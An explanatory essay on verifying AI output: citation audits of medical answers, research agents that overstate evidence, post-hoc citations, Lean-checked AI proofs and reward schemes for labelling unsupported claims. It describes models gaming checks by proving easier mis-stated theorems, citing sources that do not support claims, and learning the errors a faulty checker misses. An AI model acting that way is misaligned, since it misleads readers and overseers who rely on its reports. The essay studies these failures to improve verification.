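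Claimify struck the best balance between capturing checkable details and leaving out uncheckable ones, and with Google it also lost the least context. However, its developers ran the comparison, and GPT-4o did most of the grading. When readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, Claimify extracts nothing and labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated", which happened with 3.2 per cent of sentences. It puts any implied context it adds in square brackets so that readers can see which words are guesses, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

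### SourceCheckup and medical answers

VeriScore ignores any links in an answer and runs its own search. SourceCheckup, a program by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford, instead checks whether the sources a model gives for its medical statements support them. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), the program generates questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. A language model answers each question and gives its sources. The program then splits the answer into statements and compares them with the linked pages.

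It reports three figures:

- **URL validity:** the share of links that lead to a working page, which code can test.
- **Statement-level support:** the share of statements that at least one source in the same answer supports, in the opinion of GPT-4.
- **Response-level support:** the share of answers in which every statement has such support.

The team tested five models on 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 statement-source pairs. The figures below are from the early 2024 preprint. *Nature Communications* published the study in 2025.

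Four of the five models often gave links that didn't work. GPT-4 with web search avoided this problem, but up to 30 per cent of its statements still lacked support from its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. As few as 10 per cent of Gemini Pro's answers had full support. Questions from Reddit were the hardest. Even with web search, only 30 per cent of GPT-4's answers to them had full support.

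In one answer, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The cited page covered only biphasic devices, which send current in both directions and use less energy. A program could confirm that the page opened and was about defibrillators, but catching this error requires some knowledge of the subject or a careful comparison of the answer with the page.

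The unsupported statements seem to have clustered in certain answers. If 30 per cent of statements were unsupported at random, only about 17 per cent of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7 to the fifth power), but more than half of GPT-4's answers were. Finding one unsupported statement is therefore a reason to be more suspicious of the rest of the answer.

Statement-level support is a generous measure because a claim passes if any source in the answer supports it. A claim about dosage that links to the wrong page still passes if the right page appears two sentences later. Onweller and colleagues assign links to sentences in a way that can instead understate support.

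Doctors reviewed hundreds of the pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but the comparison favours GPT-4, because individual mistakes affect a consensus less, which makes it easier to agree with than a single doctor. A fairer test would compare GPT-4's agreement with the consensus to each doctor's agreement with the consensus of the others.

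A source that supports a claim may still not be enough for a medical decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, adds the question of whether the source is adequate for what the reader intends to do. A page can fully support a statement about a drug and still be out of date, or describe a trial in adults when the reader is asking about a child.

### Research agents in 2026

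Published figures for how often citations support their claims vary widely. Rao and colleagues mention one benchmark on which the accuracy of research agents' citations ranged from 78 to 94 per cent, and another on which the best system reached 65 per cent for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues reported 39 to 77 per cent for leading models but, like VeriScore, they counted a claim as failed even if the page merely didn't mention it. In their test, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 to 46 per cent when the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 10, so shorter investigations are at risk too.

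Most of these audits judge one claim against one page. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied conclusions that an agent draws from many sources. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole is weaker or narrower than the conclusion suggests.

The method uses two model-based searchers. One goes through all the documents a report cites and collects evidence for each main conclusion, while the other looks for exceptions, limits and contrary findings. A model then groups the evidence by topic, and a judge rates the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

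In one case, a report concluded that generating images from discrete tokens, much as a language model generates text, looked more promising than a design based on Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. The paper on Emu3, a token-based model, supported this conclusion with evidence that people preferred Emu3's images to those of SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model. But the same paper reported that Emu3 scored below SDXL on an automatic test. A checker that read only the favourable passage would have accepted the conclusion.

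The table gives results on ResearcherBench, the largest of the four sets of questions. Singha Roy and colleagues regard a rating of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe.

| System | Conclusions rated 3 or more | Conclusions rated 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 with web search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 with web search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
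| QUEST (open research agent) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

These figures cover only a report's main conclusions, so the rate for all its claims could be much lower. Models also did the extracting, searching and rating, so a small gap between two systems means little. But the gap between Gemini and the others is large, and it appeared on all four sets of questions.

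Gemini also wrote the longest reports, and systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more. Within a single system, however, reports that cited more documents were no more likely to contain smoothed conclusions, so cutting the number of citations would probably not solve the problem by itself. Opening the documents might help, since Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited.

### A page that agrees and a page the model used

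A page can support a claim even if the model never used it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation "faithful" if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited document was among those the model retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved documents says it is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites that document. The citation is correct, but almost any model can answer this without a document, so it may have matched a document to its answer afterwards. The output would look the same if the answer had come from the document. If the model had instead cited a page about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation would not even have supported the answer.

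To look for citations added afterwards, the researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. They gave it questions with five retrieved documents each and took short phrases that it had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added each phrase, with no explanation, to the end of a different document and asked the question again. If the model cited the altered document for that phrase, it had probably matched the words rather than learned anything from the document.

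When the altered document was a random one, the model cited it in 12 per cent of the cases where the phrase came up again. The figure was 57 per cent for documents the model had considered relevant but hadn't cited, and 55 per cent for documents it had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues' figure of 57 per cent is the share of planted documents that the model cited in a test designed to encourage such citations. It doesn't support their conclusion that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness, because the share among ordinary citations could be much lower. Some of the citations counted might also be faithful, since a phrase at the end of a relevant page might influence the answer. The test covered one model from 2024, which wrote each answer without citations and then rewrote it with them, making it more likely to match sources to claims it had already written.

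As with GopherCite's quotations, reliance matters little to a reader who only wants to judge the evidence. It matters more when a source turns out to be wrong. If a journal retracts a paper, a company may want to find every answer that depended on it, and if the citations were added after the answers were written, the company would find the wrong answers. Wallat and colleagues also argue that reliance matters in law and medicine, where the documents are complex enough that a reader may have trouble judging whether they support a claim.

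An agent's log lists the pages it opened, so code can flag any cited page it didn't open. The agent could have relied on at most an excerpt of such a page in the search results, which was the case for four fifths of the pages Luna cited. Opening a page doesn't prove that the agent relied on it, since the agent may still answer from memory. A stronger test would be to change the relevant fact on the page, run the model again and see whether the answer or the citation changes.

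### Citations that raise trust without being relevant

Readers may trust an answer more because it has citations, whatever the citations contain. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw answers with no citations, and others saw answers with one or five. To add citations, software searched Google for pages matching the finished answer and attached the top results. Some participants instead got random links found for other people's questions.

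Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression that also controlled for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Using random citations instead reduced that gain by 0.27 points, leaving about a third of it, or 0.13 points.

Citations seem to have raised trust slightly, with irrelevant ones having much less effect. The abstract's claim that even random citations raised trust is too strong. Their gain of 0.13 could be due to chance, because it is only about one and a half times the standard error of each of the two estimates behind it (about 0.09). Even the main result is less certain than it looks, because the tests treated some 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten.

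People checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8 per cent), and a "check" just meant moving the mouse over the number to see the web address. When people checked a random citation, they gave the answer an average score of 7.55, which was not significantly different from the score for answers with no citations. But seeing an irrelevant link did not make them trust the chatbot's later answers less.

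Checking was also associated with lower trust in general, perhaps because people check answers they already doubt. If so, readers are least likely to catch a confident falsehood with a plausible link. The software in the experiment added every link after ChatGPT had answered, so none led to a page that ChatGPT had used, and participants had no way to tell.

### What the model could record while writing

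Much of the guesswork in these methods comes from reconstructing information that would have been easier to record while the model was writing. For the paragraph about the customs union, the model could attach a record like this:

| Claim | Type | Source | Passage or data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maravia joined the customs union on 1 March 2019 | Fact | The union's list of members | "Maravia: member since 1 March 2019" |
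| It was the government's best decision | Opinion | None | None |
| Maravia's exports doubled between 2019 and 2023 | Fact | Statistics office | Export values for both years |
| Membership caused the increase | Inference | None | None |
| Exports will double again by 2030 | Forecast | Central bank | "We expect exports to double by 2030" |

The checker no longer has to split the sentences, work out what "it" and "they" refer to, search for evidence or guess how much of the text a link covers. Because the doubling and its cause are now separate claims, the export figures no longer appear to support the causal claim. The record also attributes the forecast to the central bank, which the chatbot's text did not do.

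Fixed code could then check that each quoted passage appears on the named page, that the agent opened the page before writing the claim, and that any date in the claim also appears in the passage. It could also recalculate the growth in exports and flag any sentence that has no record. A judge would still have to decide whether the other passages support their claims, but each decision would involve one claim and a short text.

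*CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how AI search engines choose their sources, told the model to tag every factual sentence with a source's ID, using instructions modelled on those already used in search products. One tag per sentence is too coarse for checking individual claims, because a single ID after "Membership caused exports to double by 2023" would seem to cover both the increase and its cause.

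A model might leave a claim out of the record, restore the wrong context or label a doubtful fact as an opinion so that no check applies. Developers could catch some of these errors by running a separate extractor such as Claimify on a sample of answers and comparing its claims with the ones the model recorded.

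## AI proofs in Lean: claims that a program can settle

Most mechanical checks compare a claim with a source, so they pass a false claim if the source contains the same error. In mathematics, a program can test the claim itself. If a theorem and its proof are written in a formal language, a proof checker can check every step. A theorem that passes is true under the definitions and assumptions in the file, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

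AI companies now publish many proofs in Lean, a formal language. Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that proof checkers catch.

### How Lean checks a proof

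A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives a complete example in one line:

`theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement is the part between the colon and `:=`. The proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which tells Lean that both sides come to the same thing when worked out. Lean builds whole numbers from 0 and an operation S, meaning "the next number", so 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition:

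a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

Applying the second rule twice and then the first gives

2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

Both sides agree, so Lean accepts the theorem. It would reject the same proof of 2 + 2 = 5.

A statement about every number, such as 0 + n = n, has infinitely many cases, so calculation alone can't settle it. A proof by induction can, in two steps. The statement holds for 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 by the first rule. If it holds for some number k, it also holds for the next number, S(k), since 0 + S(k) = S(0 + k) = S(k). The checker confirms these two steps, which together cover every n.

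A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the finished proof. Mistakes by the rest of Lean, or by an AI that helps write the proof, don't endanger the result as long as the kernel checks the whole proof. The command `#print axioms` lists the assumptions, called axioms, behind a theorem. For 2 + 2 = 4 the list is empty. Much of modern mathematics needs a few standard axioms, and anything else on the list deserves suspicion. The first example in *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction to Lean, is the statement 2 = 2 with the word `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean allows this placeholder while a proof is unfinished, but includes it in the list of axioms.

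Sonny wrote seven tiny files to find out which tricks get past these checks. All seven compile, although five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and in another, 1 counts as a prime number. The list of axioms exposed two of the tricks, and rechecking the finished proof exposed a third. The other three passed every automatic check, including one by a separate kernel written in another programming language, because they were in the definitions, where only a human reader would notice them.

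The kernel can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding faults in software. The usual protection is to run a proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner has since written a checker with a formal proof of its correctness.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

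On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a 1999 conjecture about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some setting of n on-off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves up to three switches. There are 2^n settings to try. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, according to ETH, there is some number c above zero for which every algorithm needs time 2^(cn), which grows exponentially even if c is tiny.

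To refute ETH, an algorithm must eventually beat 2^(cn) for every c, however small. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the time in OpenAI's paper is

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

where O hides a constant. Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Whatever c is, the exponent eventually falls below cn, so ETH is false.

OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. This fraction also shrinks to zero, but more slowly. Using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constants, when log n is 2^20 (about a million), the paper's fraction is 20/1,024, or 0.02, and the Lean proof's is 400/1,024, or 0.39. Either running time is enough to refute ETH. But Lean checked only the slower one, so anyone who quotes the faster one is relying on the written paper.

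In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (fragments of text). Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's first version was so hard to read that a team spent ten days rewriting it, according to a *Science* article cited in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

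That headline is misleading about the proof itself, which Lean's kernel checked. Copies of the model compared the Lean version with the printed one. Anthropic warns in its notes on the code that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says", and it kept the file with the formal statement short so that people could read it.

People outside the companies did some of that reading. Within a day of the announcement, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, had examined OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with the slower time. Totó Busnello read both companies' statements by hand but didn't compare them with the papers. Carlos Toledo, another volunteer, noticed that both Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers used a model of an ordinary computer, and that only an informal argument connected the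 two. By 6 November Toledo had reported further machine checks, using code written by Claude, that closed this gap. Novaknown reports that some of the connecting steps are still in prose, and according to Toledo's records, whether Lean's definition of ETH matches the textbook's "remains a reading, not a theorem".

People also worked on understanding the result. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof with a somewhat slower algorithm, and Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. OpenAI asked the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to organise a study of its proof with Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed ETH. Lean's check gives them good reason to believe the theorem but doesn't identify the idea that makes the algorithm work.

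The theorem is also easy to overstate. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's best algorithm tries every setting of the variables on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to help. "AI finds a faster way to solve 3-SAT" is true in the theorists' sense, but a company with a scheduling problem would gain nothing from the algorithm.

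Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis. A typical one proves that some problem is hard if ETH holds. Those proofs are still valid, and a checker would still accept them, but they no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard, though Fortnow points out that they may be hard anyway.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a model announces that it has proved the twin prime conjecture, which states that however far one counts, there is always a larger prime p for which p + 2 is also prime (as with 11 and 13). The Lean file contains this statement:

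`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → (p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime)`

The symbols mean "for every n there is a p such that, **if** p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are prime". The correct statement is "p is greater than n **and** both are prime", which uses `∧` instead of the arrow. The version with "if" has a one-line proof that chooses p = 0. Since 0 is never greater than n, the condition never applies, and the statement holds even though the proof finds no primes. Lean and every other checker would accept the proof, and its list of axioms would look normal.

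A mistake that makes the statement too strong is less dangerous, because the proof will fail. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but doesn't exclude 0, which is one of Lean's whole numbers. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false and nobody can prove it. A random slip in a precise definition will often make a difficult theorem false, so a proof is some evidence that the statement is right. But the proof is only weak evidence against slips that make the theorem easy, and pressure to produce a proof can push a model towards those.

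Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The error above is one wrong symbol in a single line, but a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those that define the sporadic groups.

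### How often the Lean code and the prose differ

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13 per cent) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. The 13 per cent figure reflects incomplete work more than bad translation. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formal versions were finished. In either case, a reader who sees "with Lean code" beside a title may wrongly assume that Lean has checked the main theorem.

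Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports the same kind of mismatch in a smaller audit, which covered the 26 Lean files behind that website's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, yet thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. Neither count measures how often current models mistranslate a theorem when asked to translate it faithfully. Measuring that would require experts to compare a random sample of formal statements with the originals.

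Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, separate two tasks that people often confuse: finding any Lean proof of a correctly translated statement, and translating a whole written argument while preserving the meaning of every definition and step. A model can succeed at the first by proving the theorem in a different way. The Lean proof then establishes the theorem but gives no assurance about the written argument. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, because the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

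They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. So no program can always translate correctly, but the result has little bearing on ordinary theorems, whose meaning experts usually agree on.

Translating proofs into Lean is now fast enough that people will do it routinely. Cook (2026) estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours (40 hours per textbook page, multiplied by 20 because research papers are denser). OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The comparison is loose, since many computers may have worked in parallel, but nobody could have hired enough specialists to do the same.

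The safest design is to fix the statement before the model starts on the proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis made with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no written paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that by the next day the Lean community had certified that the code proves the Riemann Hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts had checked that library by hand, so nobody needed to check whether the model had substituted an easier problem.

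### Yang–Mills theory and the question of credit

OpenAI's October release also included a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem.

The formal statement here is harder to judge than the one for 3-SAT, which a newcomer can understand in a few minutes. Jaffe and Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, explain that quantum mechanics represents a particle's position and velocity by abstract operators, and that everyday ideas such as a trajectory no longer apply. A formal statement must define such objects and list the conditions a theory must meet to count as existing. If the list left out a condition physicists consider essential, Lean would accept a proof of a weaker claim. Only people who know the physics can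 judge whether the list is complete.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that a committee of five experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues objected that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

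A proof checker can't detect that a paper has failed to credit earlier work, because a theorem's truth doesn't depend on who thought of it first. A reference checker wouldn't detect the omission either, because it can test only the references that the paper contains. Someone has to know the earlier work and recognise its ideas in the new proof.

### Claims that anyone can settle by running code

A program can also settle a claim about what some code produces. Szeider's figure of 2^131071 comes with a short Python script that recalculates it from the settings in OpenAI's paper, so readers can check the number by running the script. The script uses exact whole-number arithmetic and needs only Python 3.10 or later. It has a published checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if the file does.

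For such a check to repeat, the author has to fix everything that could change the output:

| What to fix | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The code | A later edit changes the method |
| The input data | The publisher revises the figures |
| Versions of the language and its libraries | An update changes a default or breaks the code |
| Settings and random seed | The program draws a different sample |
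| Order of calculation and rounding | The last digits differ |
| The expected result and allowed difference | Nobody can say whether the check passed |

In the arithmetic most software uses, rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that splits a long sum among several processors may add the numbers in a different order each time it runs. The author can avoid this problem by using exact arithmetic, as Szeider did, or can state how large a difference is acceptable.

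The result of a Lean check can depend on the version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland reports that two of its 26 files no longer compiled under the latest release. In another test, a one-line theorem used two axioms under version 4.35.0 and three under 4.36.0, although the file was unchanged. Lean had looked up a supporting fact automatically, and the new version found a different proof of it. The theorem was still true, but a check that compared its axioms with a stored list would have raised a false alarm.

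Rerunning can also require a more powerful computer than most readers have. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it. Some outputs also vary between runs no matter what the author holds constant, as Yorke found with GPT-4.1's verdicts, so a claim about a chatbot's answer may need a saved copy of the answer instead of a second run.

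A program can check a statistic in the same way by recalculating it from the data, as the verifier that Solatorio proposes for derived figures would do. But the code may still not compute what the prose claims. Suppose Maravia has two regions, one with a million workers and 4 per cent unemployment, the other with three million and 8 per cent. A model writes code that averages the two rates and reports, "Unemployment in Maravia is 6 per cent." The code gives 6 on every computer, but the sentence is false, because 280,000 of the four million workers are unemployed, which is 7 per cent.

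### Why most empirical claims can't take this form

Lean can settle a theorem because the definitions contain everything the theorem depends on. Whether unemployment in Maravia was 7 per cent depends on how many people there were out of work, but a data file contains only what a survey recorded about them. Code can show what follows from the survey data, but not whether the interviewers reached the right households or whether respondents answered honestly.

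A claim about a program's output is empirical too, but anyone can reproduce the output by running the program, which isn't possible with an election or a customs union's first four years. Laboratories can repeat some experiments, but this takes months and gives a slightly different result each time, so someone still has to judge whether the results agree.

Many empirical claims also use words that nobody has defined precisely enough for a program to check. To test whether Maravia's economy is "gathering pace", an author would have to choose a measure, a period and a minimum increase. A program could then settle the precise version, but people could still disagree about whether it means the same as the original.

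Lean can accept facts about the world as assumptions. An author could declare as axioms that Maravia's economy grew by 1.9 per cent in 2024 and by 2.4 per cent in 2025, and then prove that growth increased. The kernel would check the reasoning, which is trivial here but might not be in a long financial argument. The command `#print axioms` would list both axioms. If the author entered the fourth-quarter figure, 3.1 per cent, as growth for the whole of 2025, the proof would still pass, but a reader could see from the list which two figures to look up.

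## Training models to mark the claims they cannot support

A model writing ordinary prose can add claims that its sources don't contain. Developers can train it to leave those claims out, or to label them, for instance with "no source found", so that readers know what still needs checking. Most of the published methods below train models to leave the claims out, partly because labeling is hard to reward.

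### Writing from a fixed list of claims

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a model receives an instruction and a list of short claims, and must write a long answer that makes no claims beyond those listed. The model must use every claim in the full version of the task, but can choose the relevant ones in the partial version. One example asks for a message to a customer about a defective device, based on six claims from the company's guidelines.

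VeriScore's extractor splits each answer into claims, and a model judge decides whether each claim matches one on the list. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that appears in the answer. The full version scores the answer by F1, which combines the two, and the partial version scores it by precision alone.

The benchmark has about 1,200 examples in eight tasks. GPT-4o did best of the existing models on the full version, with an average F1 of 90.5 per cent, but only 27.9 per cent of its answers were perfect. He and colleagues conclude that even leading models hallucinate in over 70 per cent of outputs, which is too strong because an answer that only omits a claim is also imperfect. In the partial version, where omissions don't matter, 67.7 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were perfect, so about a third added something.

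A perfect score is also harder to get when there are more claims. GPT-4o's F1 was about 92 per cent on biographies with an average of 50 claims and about 93 per cent on expert questions with 13 or 14, but 7.7 per cent of the biographies were perfect, compared with 47.4 per cent of the expert answers. More claims also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, and one wrong verdict can spoil a perfect score. The two commercial models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

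In the hardest task, the researchers swapped the names of famous people, so that a model had to write, for example, a biography of Oscar Wilde as the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics. GPT-4o's F1 fell to 74.6 per cent. Claude scored 1.0 per cent because it consistently refused to write something false. Refusals count as failures in this task, though many users would want some warning. A model that could mark claims could instead write the biography as instructed and label the parts that appear wrong.

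### One sentence, right under one list and wrong under another

He and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to do the task better. They first fine-tuned it on answers that matched their lists closely. For the second stage, they made pairs of better and worse answers by deleting some claims from a list at random and having the model write a new answer from the rest.

Suppose the full list states that Maravia's economy grew by 2.4 per cent in 2025 and that the country joined the customs union in 2019. The original answer mentions both facts, and the new one mentions only growth. If the prompt contains the full list, the original answer is better because the new one omits a claim, but with the short list the new answer is better because the original adds a claim that isn't on the list. The sentence about the customs union is true in both cases, so the model has to learn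 to follow the list instead of its own knowledge.

Each pair goes into training in only one of these two forms. To choose, the researchers give a reference model the instruction without any list and compare how likely it finds the last 20 or so fragments of each answer:

score = σ(average log-probability of the original's ending − average log-probability of the new answer's ending)

As in Quote-Tuning, σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. A high score suggests that the deleted claims mattered to the answer, so training favours the original; otherwise it favours the shorter version. This keeps the model from learning that an answer with little content is always acceptable.

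The average F1 rose from 69.1 to 81.9 per cent after the first stage and to 91.0 per cent after the second, slightly above GPT-4o's score. Nearly half of the gain came from the one task with swapped names, where the score rose from 23.7 to 81.0 per cent. Much of what the model learned was therefore to follow an implausible list. On the partial version, 52.9 per cent of its answers were perfect, still well below GPT-4o's share.

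A program could get a perfect score by pasting the list into the answer. In a test of this by He and colleagues, a model judge gave the result 2.01 out of 5 for following the instruction, compared with 3.92 for the trained model.

The skill is useful when something else has already filtered the claims, because filtering does little good if the model writing the final answer puts rejected claims back in. In one test, a larger model drafted an answer to a question such as which politicians were born in a certain city, checked each claim by answering questions about it several times, and kept the claims that won a majority. When the trained model wrote the final answer from the surviving claims, 86.0 per cent of the claims in it were correct, compared with 65.9 per cent when the untrained Llama wrote it.

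### When it pays to mark a claim

Precise Information Control trains a model to leave out unsupported claims rather than label them. A simplified scheme that scores each claim separately illustrates what a reward for labelling would require, though no one has tested it in this form.

| What the model does with a claim | Reward |
|---|---|
| Offers it as supported, and it passes the check | 1 |
| Offers it as supported, and it fails | −L |
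| Marks it as unsupported | r |
| Leaves it out | 0 |

If the claim has a probability p of passing, offering it as supported earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is at least as good as marking it when

p − (1 − p)L ≥ r

p(1 + L) ≥ r + L

p ≥ (r + L) / (1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 3 and no reward for marking (r = 0), the model should offer support for a claim only if it has at least a 75 per cent chance of passing. With r = 0.2, the threshold rises to 3.2/4, or 80 per cent. If the model offers support for a claim with a 78 per cent chance, it scores 0.78 − 0.66 = 0.12 on average. This is more than 0 but less than 0.2, so the model should offer support when r = 0 and mark the claim when r = 0.2.

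p is the chance that a claim passes the check, which can differ greatly from the chance that it is true. A model may assign a probability near 1 to a fact that no available source states. The claim's chance of passing is then close to zero, so marking it earns more reward, as it should.

No single value of r, the reward for each marked claim, makes marking better than omission without also rewarding padding. If r is positive, the model can increase its score without limit by adding marked claims. At r = 0.2, fifty marked guesses about the hobbies of Maravia's finance minister earn 10 points, as many as ten supported claims that all pass. If r is zero, marking and omission score the same, so even slight pressure to be brief will favour omission. If r is negative, omission always scores higher.

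A developer can avoid this by treating requested and unrequested claims differently. Suppose someone asks for Maravia's growth, inflation and unemployment, and the software has a list of these three fields. The reward could deduct 0.2 for an empty field and give 0 for a claim marked as unsupported. If the model has no source for unemployment, it scores 0 by giving a figure and marking it, but loses 0.2 by leaving the field blank, so it gives the marked figure. It gains nothing by adding a marked claim that nobody requested, such as one about the minister's hobbies. The threshold for offering support is still 75 per cent.

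This scheme suits forms and tables, where code can specify what the answer must contain. For an open question, a person or a model would have to decide that, and might decide wrongly. The scheme also doesn't make the marked figure accurate. The model could enter a random number and label it, so the label would have to be hard to miss.

### What a faulty checker teaches

So far the only uncertainty has been whether a claim will pass. But a checker can reject good claims and accept bad ones. Let q be the chance that the source really does support the claim, a the checker's false-alarm rate and m its miss rate. Then

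p = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)m

With L = 3 and r = 0, offering support still pays when p is at least 0.75, but the chance of real support needed to get there changes:

| Checker | Lowest q at which offering support pays |
|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 75% |
| Rejects 10% of supported claims | 83% |
| Passes 20% of unsupported claims | 69% |
| Rejects 30% of supported claims | Never |

In the last row, even a supported claim passes only 70 per cent of the time. Offering it unmarked loses points on average, so the model scores best by marking or omitting every claim. If a checker passes more than 75 per cent of unsupported claims, even offering an invented claim unmarked gains points on average.

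A checker's average miss rate also understates the problem, because a checker might miss 5 per cent of unsupported claims overall but nearly all those of one kind. For instance, a test for exact wording passes almost every accurate quotation, including those that don't support the claims beside them. Training makes whatever earns reward more common, so the model will tend to produce more of the errors that the checker misses.

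### Stated confidence thresholds

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper by Kalai and colleagues, proposes a similar reward for questions with one answer. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). If L = t/(1 − t) and r = 0, the formula above gives

L / (1 + L) = t

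so the penalty and the stated threshold agree. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, as in the illustration. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

Padding isn't a problem here because each question gets one response. Even if a developer rewarded "I don't know", the model could earn that reward only once per question. Padding becomes possible only when the model decides how many claims to make.

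OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title, gives figures that show how much the penalty matters. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24 per cent of questions correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly. Per 100 questions, they would score:

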